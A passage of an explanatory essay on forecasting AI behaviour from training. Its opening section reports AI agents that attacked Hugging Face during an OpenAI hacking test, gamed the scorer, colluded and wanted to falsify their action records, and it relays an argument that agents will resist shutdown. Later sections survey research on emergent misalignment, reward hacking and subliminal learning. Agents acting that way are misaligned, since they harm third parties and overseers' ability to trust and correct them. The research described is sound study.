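However, the catalogue includes only cases in which something went wrong, so it can't show how often reward hacking happens. The tic-tac-toe player also had no model of people, so its behaviour is weak evidence about how a system that understands people would treat them. In cases like this, programmers can find the loophole, close it and run the training again. Byrnes goes well beyond the catalogue's cases in arguing that this will stop working once an agent can foresee that its developers might shut it down or change it, because it will then take steps to prevent them.

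### The Hugging Face incident

A newer case, from July 2026, involved much more capable agents. While OpenAI was testing their hacking skill with a test called ExploitGym, some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine the agents' messages and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack.

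The agents were mainly concerned with how the test would score them. Many could not complete their tasks in the permitted way, and they looked for a general method of getting a passing score anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, and secondarily to find answers. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Many wanted to falsify the record of their actions, but in the cases the investigators saw, they aimed to fool the scorer.

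The effort was unnecessary. Within hours, the agents had found a shortcut, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have submitted them and received full marks.

This fits Byrnes's prediction well. When the agents could not score in the intended way, they looked for another, disregarding the rules and the interests of an uninvolved company. They also paid little attention to whether their written reasoning would reveal what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues suggest that they may have learned this through reinforcement learning, because OpenAI tries to avoid training on its models' reasoning. The agents had also read the paper that describes the test, and their ideas about scoring might have come from it.

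Other details fit less well. Some agents risked ruining their own results to get information for the rest, which an agent concerned only with its own score would not normally do. Many of these agents thought they were already disqualified and so had little to lose. But the investigators also found a general inclination to help other agents, and one researcher said the agents had learned to collaborate in some of their training. That inclination would then be an effect of the training tasks, which the term "reinforcement learning" does not specify.

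The test's set-up could also explain the agents' behavior. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets can't be attacked in the intended way. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once, some of them for days, so a few agents' discoveries could spread to many others. A reader of a Planned Obsolescence blog post on the incident suggested that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task, and that hiding information and influencing the evaluator were useful ways to do so. This is close to Byrnes's own account of search, but it doesn't require the agents to be indifferent to people in general.

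Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same agents only solvable tasks, or by giving the same impossible tasks to versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning. The investigators couldn't make these comparisons. They couldn't query the main model, an internal one that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, and OpenAI removed some details of its training from their report. Their work didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, to read most of the material, and they warn that its summaries may be too charitable. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to examine whether particular reinforcement-learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

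### What would count against the argument

A commenter asked Byrnes whether he would change his mind if reinforcement learning came to dominate training and models still weren't ruthless. He replied that the amount of computation isn't what matters, because reinforcement learning can use a lot of it while contributing little information. He then described three results that would surprise him to different degrees.

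| Result | Would Byrnes be confused? |
|---|---|
| A company skips pretraining, trains a model from random weights with automatically checked rewards alone, and the model isn't ruthless | Definitely |
| Reinforcement learning makes a model's written reasoning unrecognisable in any language, and the model isn't ruthless | Probably |
| Trained models do things that their base models would do with a probability of around $10^{-100}$, even with the best sampling methods | Maybe |

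He added that being confused is weaker than changing his mind, because he might find an explanation that saved the theory. The first result would be the clearest, but companies have little reason to give up pretraining. A program that learned only a board game from random weights wouldn't count, because it would have no chance to treat people well or badly. The third result concerns the premise that language models get their abilities from imitation, and wouldn't by itself show whether they had become ruthless.

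A laboratory could test another implication of Byrnes's view now. If reinforcement learning dilutes the good behaviour that models get from human text, models with the same starting weights should become more willing to harm others for a higher score as this training continues. The tests would have to include situations in which the models believe nobody will find out. If much longer training on ordinary, solvable tasks with behaviour-based rewards produced no such increase across several independent runs, that would be evidence against his view. If the increase appeared only when training included impossible tasks or badly designed scorers, the choice of tasks would be a better predictor than the kind of algorithm.

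## Forecasting abilities from a recipe and its scale

Nobody can check Byrnes's forecast until someone builds the kind of agent he describes. Forecasts of a language model's performance are easier to check. Developers can predict a large model's loss quite accurately from small runs if they change only the scale of the training recipe (the size of the model, the amount of data and the amount of computation). Predicting what the large model will be able to do is much harder.

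### Loss and compute

When developers enlarge a model and its training data together, the next-token loss on new text falls along a smooth curve. Kaplan and colleagues described this curve as a power law in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). A common form is

$$L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-b}$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation and $a$ and $b$ are positive constants. $L_\infty$ is the part of the loss that no amount of computation can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the rest of the loss by the same factor, $10^{-b}$.

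For example, suppose that runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of computation end with losses of 3.000, 2.794 and 2.631. The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.206 and the second by 0.163, which is 0.79 times as much. If every further tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.79 times as much as the one before, a run with a million units will end at about 2.25, and no run will get below 2.0.

OpenAI made such a forecast for GPT-4's final loss on a collection of internal code. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company fitted the formula to models trained in the same way with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results, and the final loss matched it closely.

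Developers find the three constants by training small models, because the constants depend on the data and the architecture and can't be derived from the next-token formula. A successful loss forecast therefore shows that a recipe behaves regularly as it is scaled up, but it is little evidence of what one could have predicted from the algorithm's description.

OpenAI also used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation to predict one of its abilities, the share of problems it would solve on part of a programming test. But the same report describes a task on which larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 did much better than any of them. The task asks whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of how it turned out.

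### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They concluded that extrapolating the performance of smaller models is not enough to predict such abilities. Typically, models up to a certain size do no better than chance on a task, and larger ones do far better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) includes multi-step reasoning, translation from a few examples and specialised coding tasks among such abilities.

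Schaeffer and colleagues (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and scores 1 if all ten are right and 0 otherwise. A model that gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$.

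| Accuracy per token | Share of ten-token answers entirely right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

When an answer is ten tokens long and every token must be right, increasing the accuracy per token from 0.8 to 0.95 raises the share of perfect answers from 0.11 to 0.60. A model with an accuracy per token of 0.5 gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it would probably score zero on a test of 100 questions and seem to lack the ability. These shares are the accuracy per token raised to the tenth power. LeCun used the same formula to argue that errors compound, and in both cases it relies on the questionable assumption that errors are independent.

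*Agentic Large Language Models* explains that the loss and the probabilities of individual tokens improve smoothly across the same models. A forecaster could therefore measure accuracy per token in small models, extrapolate it and convert the result into a share of perfect answers. The forecaster must know in advance which smooth measure to use, which is easiest when each question has one correct text. No such measure is obvious for finding a new proof or breaking into a computer, where many different texts would succeed.

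The jump still matters despite the critique. A program with one wrong token in ten usually won't run, so a user who needs working code gains almost nothing until the model's accuracy is high. For safety, the all-or-nothing score may well be the one that matters, while the smooth measure is useful as an early warning.

### Lucky and unlucky seeds

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, reports that some jumps remain even when researchers use a smooth measure. One explanation is the random seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained models with many seeds on artificial tasks that require generalising to longer inputs. They also studied multiple-choice questions and grammar. At some sizes, some runs had learned the skill and others hadn't, with few in between. As the models grew, the share of successful runs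 rose gradually.

Suppose that a run scores 90% if it learns a skill and 10% if it doesn't, and that 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of seeds learn it at four increasing model sizes. The average score rises steadily from 26% to 42%, 58% and 74%. But a developer who trains one model of each size will see only scores of 10% and 90%. There is a 54% chance that the scores will be low up to some size and high at every larger size, which looks like an ability that appears at a threshold.

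Some of these experiments have a real threshold, the size at which results first split into two groups. It is well below the size at which most seeds succeed. The split also appeared when the researchers measured loss instead of accuracy, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain it.

If large models behave in the same way, even someone who understood a recipe perfectly could predict only the probability that the next run acquires a given skill. Repeating small runs could also reveal an ability early. If 5% of seeds learn a skill at some size, a single run will probably not learn it, but ten runs have a 40% chance of including at least one that does. Developers can afford to repeat runs only for small models, and the evidence so far also comes from small models.

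### How often trends hold on individual tasks

Predicting a model's score on a task from its loss on ordinary text often fails, even though the loss itself is predictable. Lourie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined data and models from earlier studies and usually found no predictable relationship between scale and performance on a given task. On some tasks the scores rose and then fell, on others they had no trend, and on others they jumped.

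A lower loss didn't always mean a better score. Changing the training text, the text used to measure the loss, or the task could change the trend, and a trend that held in one experimental set-up could disappear in another. Lourie and colleagues advise researchers to check that a task scales predictably in their own set-up before relying on the trend.

They limit their conclusion to current practice and accept that better measurement methods might reveal regularities that existing ones miss. One recent proposal is to give small models hints on tests where they would otherwise score almost zero, so that their scores show a trend to extrapolate. But in general, a forecaster can't assume that an ability will follow the loss curve just because the loss has followed it for several orders of magnitude.

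### Curves for reinforcement learning

Forecasting is less developed for reinforcement learning, although developers now use a lot of computation for it. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI used more than ten times as much computation for reinforcement learning in o3 as in o1. To find out whether the results of such training are predictable, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues ran experiments that took over 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly training a model with 8 billion weights to solve mathematics problems.

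They held back 1,000 problems from training and measured the share of answers the model got right as training went on. A power law fitted this pass rate poorly, so they used an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the pass rate at the start and $A$ is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. The model has made half the total gain when the computation reaches $C_{\text{mid}}$, and a larger $B$ makes the rise steeper. The table compares two made-up recipes that both start from a pass rate of 0.2.

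| Processor-hours | Recipe 1 ($A$ = 0.6, $C_{\text{mid}}$ = 4,000, $B$ = 2) | Recipe 2 ($A$ = 0.7, $C_{\text{mid}}$ = 16,000, $B$ = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 16,000 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| 100,000 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

A developer who stopped at 16,000 hours and compared the pass rates would choose the first recipe, which is worse in the long run. Khatri and colleagues found real cases of this. For example, training on small batches of problems looked better early on but had a lower ceiling than training on large ones.

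Longer answers also raised the ceiling but slowed early progress. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and surpassed the 8-billion-weight model's final performance with a sixth of the computation. Two newer versions of the policy-gradient loss, GSPO and CISPO, led to considerably higher ceilings than DAPO.

The precision of the arithmetic also mattered. Separate programs generate the answers and update the weights, and rounding makes them compute slightly different probabilities for each token. In one comparison, using 32-bit numbers in the model's last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. This change did not alter the objective, the update rule or the source of the reward.

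Other choices, such as how the program keeps its processors busy while generating answers of different lengths, mainly affected speed. Dividing GRPO's advantage by the standard deviation, which some researchers avoid because of the bias described earlier, made little difference.

These effects depend on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Most of the ceilings were similar, even with DAPO's loss or the lower precision, though precision mattered again in a larger model. A forecaster who knew only that a developer had chosen DAPO or 32-bit numbers couldn't predict how much the choice would change the result.

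Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a 100,000-hour run, and it closely predicted the second half. Three identical runs had estimated ceilings within about 0.02 of each other. Some less stable recipes departed from their curves.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) confirms that such forecasts in mathematics are reliable up to twice the observed computation, but finds more variation in coding and planning. It also reports that the levelling-off usually appears only late in training, beyond what most researchers can afford. Before that, a straight line against the logarithm of the computation fits about as well as a curve with a ceiling. If each doubling added 0.05 to a pass rate of 0.5, the line would reach the maximum of 1 after ten doublings. An estimate of the ceiling from early training therefore depends heavily on the choice of formula.

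These forecasts mostly cover a doubling of computation and require data from the first half of the same run, whereas OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 covered a ten-thousandfold increase and used other, smaller models. They also predict performance only on problems from the same collection as the training problems. Results on AIME 2024 followed a similar trend, but that is also a mathematics test, and the curves give no estimate of what the model will learn to do outside mathematics and code.

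### What a description adds to an early curve

The forecasts so far use only numbers from training runs. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a written description of the run improves such forecasts. They collected 682 public training runs of language models: 150 each of pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from organised projects, and 232 that individuals and groups had posted on Hugging Face. Forecasters saw the first 20% of a run and predicted its loss or reward at eight later points.

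The forecasters included 11 language models, each tested under up to three conditions. The first provided only the curve. The second added the numerical settings, such as the learning rate and model size. The third added a description of the task and excerpts from the training code.

The researchers measured skill by comparing a forecast's error with the error from repeating the last observed value. Skill is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 if the errors are equal, and negative if the forecast is worse. In one pretraining run, the loss had fallen to 6.79 by the cutoff and ended at 5.14. Given the full description, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 predicted a final loss of 4.98. Its average error over the eight points was 0.045, compared with 1.24 for repeating the last value, which gives a skill of 0.96. When it was given only the curve, its skill was 0.53.

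That run is unusual. The table gives average results for some of the models and combines pretraining and fine-tuning under "loss curves". LC-PFN is a neural network trained on artificial learning curves, and it takes only the numbers as input.

| Forecaster | Loss curves: curve only | With settings | With settings, description and code | Reinforcement learning: curve only | With settings, description and code |
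|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.01 | −0.15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.61 | −0.05 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.04 | −0.19 | −0.47 | −0.01 | −0.11 |
| LC-PFN | 0.62 | | | 0.13 | |

The best forecast of loss curves used no description. The settings changed the skill of most of the stronger models by less than 0.02, and the description and code helped some models and harmed others. They were more useful for reinforcement learning, where the early curve is noisy, but only some models gained there.

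The description did help when the early curve was misleading. Many runs begin with a warmup, in which the learning rate rises gradually from a low value. Slow early progress therefore doesn't mean the model has nearly finished learning. On pretraining runs where warmup took up at least half of the visible curve, the full description cut Claude Opus 5's error by about a third.

A further test suggests that the models mainly used the description to recognise the kind of run. Xinran Zhao and colleagues replaced each run's description and settings with those of a different run from the same project, and the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna hardly changed. This may be partly because the texts contained little information. The 150 pretraining runs shared only six descriptions, and the code excerpts were examples from the project that might not match the code actually used.

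Correct information could also make forecasts worse. Some fine-tuning runs went through the same examples several times, which lets a model memorise them and lowers its loss. Given this information, Claude Opus 5 predicted a typical fall in loss 2.7 times as large as the real one. In one such run, the loss was 0.625 at the cutoff and 0.526 at the end. Claude Opus 5 predicted 0.535 from the curve alone and 0.210 when also given the description.

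### Predicting without a curve

The models forecast poorly when the researchers gave them only the description and settings, without the curve. Over 100 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol's error was 1.32 times that of repeating the value at the 20% mark, and Claude Opus 5's was 1.57 times. Using the average curve of similar runs gave a ratio of 1.53. With a tenth of the run visible, both models' errors fell to about half the error from repeating the last value.

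But the descriptions were quite informative about which runs would do better. On a separate set of 100 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol predicted the final losses without seeing any training curves. Among the 20 runs from each source, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.61 to 0.82 with the actual losses, where 1 would be a perfect ordering.

In another task, the models had to match two complete curves to two sets of settings from the same series of experiments. Five of nine models were right 82 to 86% of the time, and three did no better than chance. When the researchers made the match using the models' forecasts from the first 20% of each curve, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were right only about half the time. They could recognise a setting's effect in a complete curve, but couldn't predict how the two runs would differ.

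Forecasters could tell which of two similar-looking runs would win when a description stated a specific difference between them. Xinran Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models for 500 steps each. In half of them, the program stopped updating the embeddings (the numbers that represent each token) after step 150. Forecasters saw only the first 100 steps. In the 36 pairs that differed only in this change, choosing the run that was ahead at step 100 was right 46% of the time. When given a sentence describing the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 picked the winner in all 36 pairs.

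GPT-5.6 Sol forecast each run separately. From the description, it estimated that the change would raise the final loss by 0.098, and the measured increase was 0.116. From the training script, which contained the same change as code, it predicted that the loss would fall by 0.059.

With the description, GPT-5.6 Sol got all 36 of the main pairs right and Claude Opus 5 got 35, while both were close to chance when given only the settings. But a forecaster could also have got all 36 right by assuming that every described change does harm. The researchers therefore ran another 72 models in which some changes hurt and others helped, because the program stopped updating the embeddings early and later resumed. Assuming harm scored 50% on these models.

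These results cover one mechanism with large effects in models of 124 million weights. They show that a language model can predict the direction of a stated change's effect before that effect is visible. A general account of next-token training would have fitted both runs in each pair equally well.

Seeing related runs improved forecasts more than studying the same run for longer. Adding the complete curves of three related runs to GPT-5.6 Sol's prompt cut its error by 39%, while adding three random runs made almost no difference. Letting the models run code and search the literature changed their skill by at most 0.11 and cost 2 to 18 times as much.

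### Runs that nobody could forecast

All the methods did badly on the public runs from Hugging Face. Claude Opus 5's skill fell to 0.31 and LC-PFN's to 0.07. Sparse and noisy records seem to explain much of this, since removing points from the better-recorded curves and adding noise made them almost as hard to fit as the public runs. On the reinforcement-learning runs in this group, the language models tested forecast about as well as repeating the last value would.

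Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to predict continued improvement in reinforcement learning. About half of its forecasts for the organised projects fell outside the range of values that the run reached.

Forecasting breakdowns was hard too. The researchers took 100 runs that failed, for example because the reward collapsed or the loss jumped and never recovered, and paired each with two healthy runs. When the failure was 2% of the planned training away, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each rated a failing run as riskier than a healthy one 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When it was 10% away, Claude Opus 5 did so 61% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 67%.

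In a simulation of live monitoring that allowed false alarms on one healthy run in five, GPT-5.6 Sol caught 36% of the failures. A simple statistical program that used only the curves caught 41%. A threshold on the KL divergence caught 51%, but the researchers had used the same quantity to define 38 of the 100 failures. The study didn't use the runs' outputs, gradients or saved weights, which might give better warnings.

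The forecasts of training runs concern only losses and rewards. Xinran Zhao and colleagues also forecast the progress of AI agents working on research tasks, measured by the best score an agent had reached so far. No forecaster given the early part of a single agent's run did better than repeating the last value. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, given the first 20% of all the runs on each task, ranked the tasks fairly well by how much improvement remained, with rank correlations of about 0.7. Neither kind of forecast shows whether anyone can predict which new abilities a training run will produce, or the unforeseen changes of character that some narrow training causes.

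### Expert forecasts of benchmark scores

People outside the labs usually have neither a leading model's recipe nor its training curves, so they forecast abilities from published scores. Recent forecasts, including those of METR's time horizons, have tended to be too low. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, reports in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

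Scores can change quickly, as they did on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best model scored about 5% when the set appeared in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But the corrections can't explain most of the rise, because even if errors had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to get right, a model that could solve all the others would have scored 58%.

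The scoring may have hidden some of the earlier progress. A problem counts as solved only if the final answer is right, so a model could get individual steps right fairly often and still score close to zero, as in Byrnes's example of a problem with twenty steps. Measuring the individual steps in July 2025 would have given a forecaster more data to extrapolate from.

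## Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

Some training runs have changed models in ways that nobody was looking for, even though the researchers knew the algorithm, the data and the starting model. The best-known case is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task leads to harmful behaviour on unrelated ones. Researchers discovered it by accident, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026).

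### Insecure code

In a 2025 paper, Betley and colleagues described fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, with answers that contained security holes the user hadn't asked for. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. It also sometimes gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming, praising dictators or recommending crimes. *Nature* later published a version of the paper.

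The size of the effect depends on the test. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions the team had selected, but only 6% on 48 questions it had fixed in advance. A second model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a minimum that excludes gibberish. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites later work in which changing the judge or the threshold substantially shifted the measured rate for the same answers.

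OpenAI researchers soon found the effect in other subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Wrong answers in every field led to broad misalignment, while correct answers to the same questions did not. When a user wanted to make money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme or counterfeiting. A language model had written the wrong answers. Data from people produced broad misalignment only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned one had become slightly incoherent.

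Researchers still disagree about why the behaviour spreads. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's earlier safety training. If that were the whole explanation, fine-tuning should have little effect on a model without safety training. But Miles Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

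### The same code for a different purpose

Betley's control experiment matters more for predicting such results than the effect itself. The researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for teaching, such as in a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) gives the same account and adds that training on secure code did not cause broad misalignment either.

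The objective, the update rule and the target outputs were the same with both kinds of request, so someone who checked only the training script and the target code would have missed what decided the outcome. Lowering the next-token loss makes insecure code more likely after the requests in the training data, but the formula doesn't specify how this affects answers to other requests.

The control may not work in every model. Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a much smaller model, with a different judge. Between 1.8 and 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% after training on the version for teaching. The stated purpose had a small effect on the first training step, which raised the probability of misaligned answers more for plain insecure code in 69% of 75 groups of test prompts. The difference was about 7% of the effect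 that the two datasets had in common. These results come from one model in which misalignment was rare, so they are weak evidence against the original result, but they suggest that even the control's outcome depends on the starting model.

### Spread from rewards

Reinforcement learning can cause the same kind of spread. Miles Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini with graders that rewarded wrong answers about code, health, law or car maintenance, and in many cases the model became broadly misaligned. Since the model received only scores, the researchers infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. This supports the suggestion by Byrnes's critic that a few bits of reward can change a model's dispositions, and it is more direct evidence than mathematics scores. However, a developer would not normally reward bad answers on purpose.

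Developers sometimes reward bad behaviour by accident. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model in environments from the company's production training. The model learned to reward hack and then misbehaved more widely. The misbehaviour spread less if the model was told during training that the hack was acceptable. In a similar experiment in OpenAI's study, reward hacking on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but did not cause broad misalignment. Knowing that a model has learned to reward hack is therefore not enough to predict how far its misbehaviour will spread.

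Giving permission for unwanted behaviour during training and then leaving the permission out in use is called inoculation prompting. Two papers introduced it under the same main title. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, sketch a mathematical model of why it works. In simplified form, training with an instruction changes the behaviour in ordinary use by

$$k\,(T^* - T_s)$$

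where $T^*$ is the rate of the behaviour that training pushes towards, $T_s$ is the rate that the instruction already produces before training, and $k$ is the share of the change that carries over to prompts without the instruction. Suppose that every training example shows the bad behaviour, so $T^*$ is 100%, and that half of any change carries over. An instruction that already produces the behaviour 80% of the time leaves a change of 10 percentage points in ordinary use. One that produces it only 10% of the time leaves 45 points.

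The model implies that an instruction works better if it elicits the bad behaviour more strongly, and Wichers and colleagues found the same in experiments. Developers can measure $T_s$ before training, so they can choose an instruction without an expensive training run. But a small $k$ also prevents useful skills from carrying over. Some models refuse to misbehave even when told to, and *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that its instructions often failed to elicit the unwanted behaviour.

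Tan and colleagues (2025), in the other *Inoculation Prompting* paper, found that inoculated models still gave misaligned answers on rare occasions. Inoculation also had unexplained side effects. When the training answers were in Spanish and capital letters, an instruction meant to stop the model from learning Spanish also changed how much it learned to write in capitals.

### Traits passed on through numbers

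The training data in emergent misalignment contained something bad, but Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can also acquire a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. They called this subliminal learning. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After removing any reference to the trait, they fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the numbers. The student also came to prefer owls. Traits also passed through code and written reasoning.

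Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains the result for a single small training step, provided that teacher and student start from the same weights. Suppose each model has two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, both starting at 0. A model's preference for owls is $w_1$, and its output on a number prompt is $0.5w_1 + 2w_2$. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its $w_1$ to 0.1, so its output on the number prompt rises from 0 to 0.05.

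The student then takes one gradient step towards the teacher's number output, using the squared loss and a learning rate of 1. Its error is 0.05, so $w_1$ rises by 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 and $w_2$ by 0.05 × 2 = 0.1. The student now has a quarter of the teacher's preference for owls, although no training example mentioned them.

The same calculation works for any number of weights. Let $\delta$ be the teacher's small change in weights and $J$ the table of slopes of the outputs with respect to the weights. The teacher's outputs shift by about $J\delta$, and the student's step towards them is $\alpha J^\top J\delta$. The product of the two changes is

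$$\delta \cdot (\alpha J^\top J \delta) = \alpha\,\lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the inputs are. If the teacher's change came from a gradient step on some loss, then to a first approximation the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) derives a version of this result for image classifiers.

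Shared starting weights matter because the slopes depend on the weights. If the student started from different weights and its number output had a slope of −0.5 for $w_1$, the same error would reduce its preference for owls.

This is a rare case in which the update rule and one fact about the starting weights together imply a surprising behaviour. The proof takes a few lines of calculus, and anyone could have written it years earlier, but Cloud and colleagues offered it to explain behaviour they had already observed.

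The theorem also covers only one step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't guarantee later steps will still point towards the teacher. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tested longer training on small networks that classify handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits, and the student learned to match only the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise.

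The students had never trained on a digit, but they classified 55% of real ones correctly on average, where chance is 10%. Their updates were almost at right angles to the direction that would improve digit recognition, with an average cosine of 0.0075, but on 78% of steps they had a small component in that direction. When Kitkana and Arora removed that component from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, while the students matched the extra outputs just as well.

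*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to forecast which traits will pass from teacher to student in language models. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts a model's activations in a fairly constant direction, and a student trained on numbers the instructed model generates learns a similar shift. The researchers added the shift for each of 16 animals to an untrained student's activations. The more this increased the student's preference for an animal, the more the student preferred that animal after training, with a rank correlation of 0.75 in one model. For four animals the added shift had no effect, and none of those preferences passed to the student.

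Their account and the theorem both suggest that teacher and student need to be the same model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also argues that they must share starting weights. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, observed transfer between models with different starting weights, training text, sizes and even architectures.

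Transfer was usually much weaker when the student's starting weights and order of pretraining data both differed from the teacher's. Tang and colleagues counted how many students preferred the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did. Among models with 160 million weights, 97% of students that were copies of the teacher met this test, with a median increase of 35 percentage points. Of the students that differed in both ways, 19% met it, with a median increase of 0.8 points, although one student gained 61. The theorem gives a condition under which transfer must begin, but it doesn't rule out transfer without it.

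Part of the signal was in how often each number appeared. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that had the same frequencies. The random numbers preserved 40 to 92% of the transfer between identical models in one family and 5 to 36% in another.

Training settings also affect whether traits transfer. Blank and colleagues found that traits did not transfer under plain stochastic gradient descent, and concluded that transfer in language models requires an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight. But Tang and colleagues got traits to transfer with plain stochastic gradient descent by using a much higher learning rate.

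### Explaining the spread by characters

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a popular explanation of emergent misalignment in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, or personas, in order to predict what people write, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give that answer to that request, and expect training to make the Assistant more like that character.

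This explains Betley's control. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's code is probably malicious or careless, whereas someone who writes insecure code for a security course is helping. Inoculation prompting works for the same reason, since the instruction changes what the behaviour implies about the character. The explanation also covers stranger cases, such as a model that learned to use old-fashioned bird names and then stated that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century.

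Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations down into separate features, to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding it to the original model's activations caused misalignment, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed misalignment. In a model trained on insecure code, fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples also reversed the misalignment, which suggests that the earlier training had not destroyed the model's original character.

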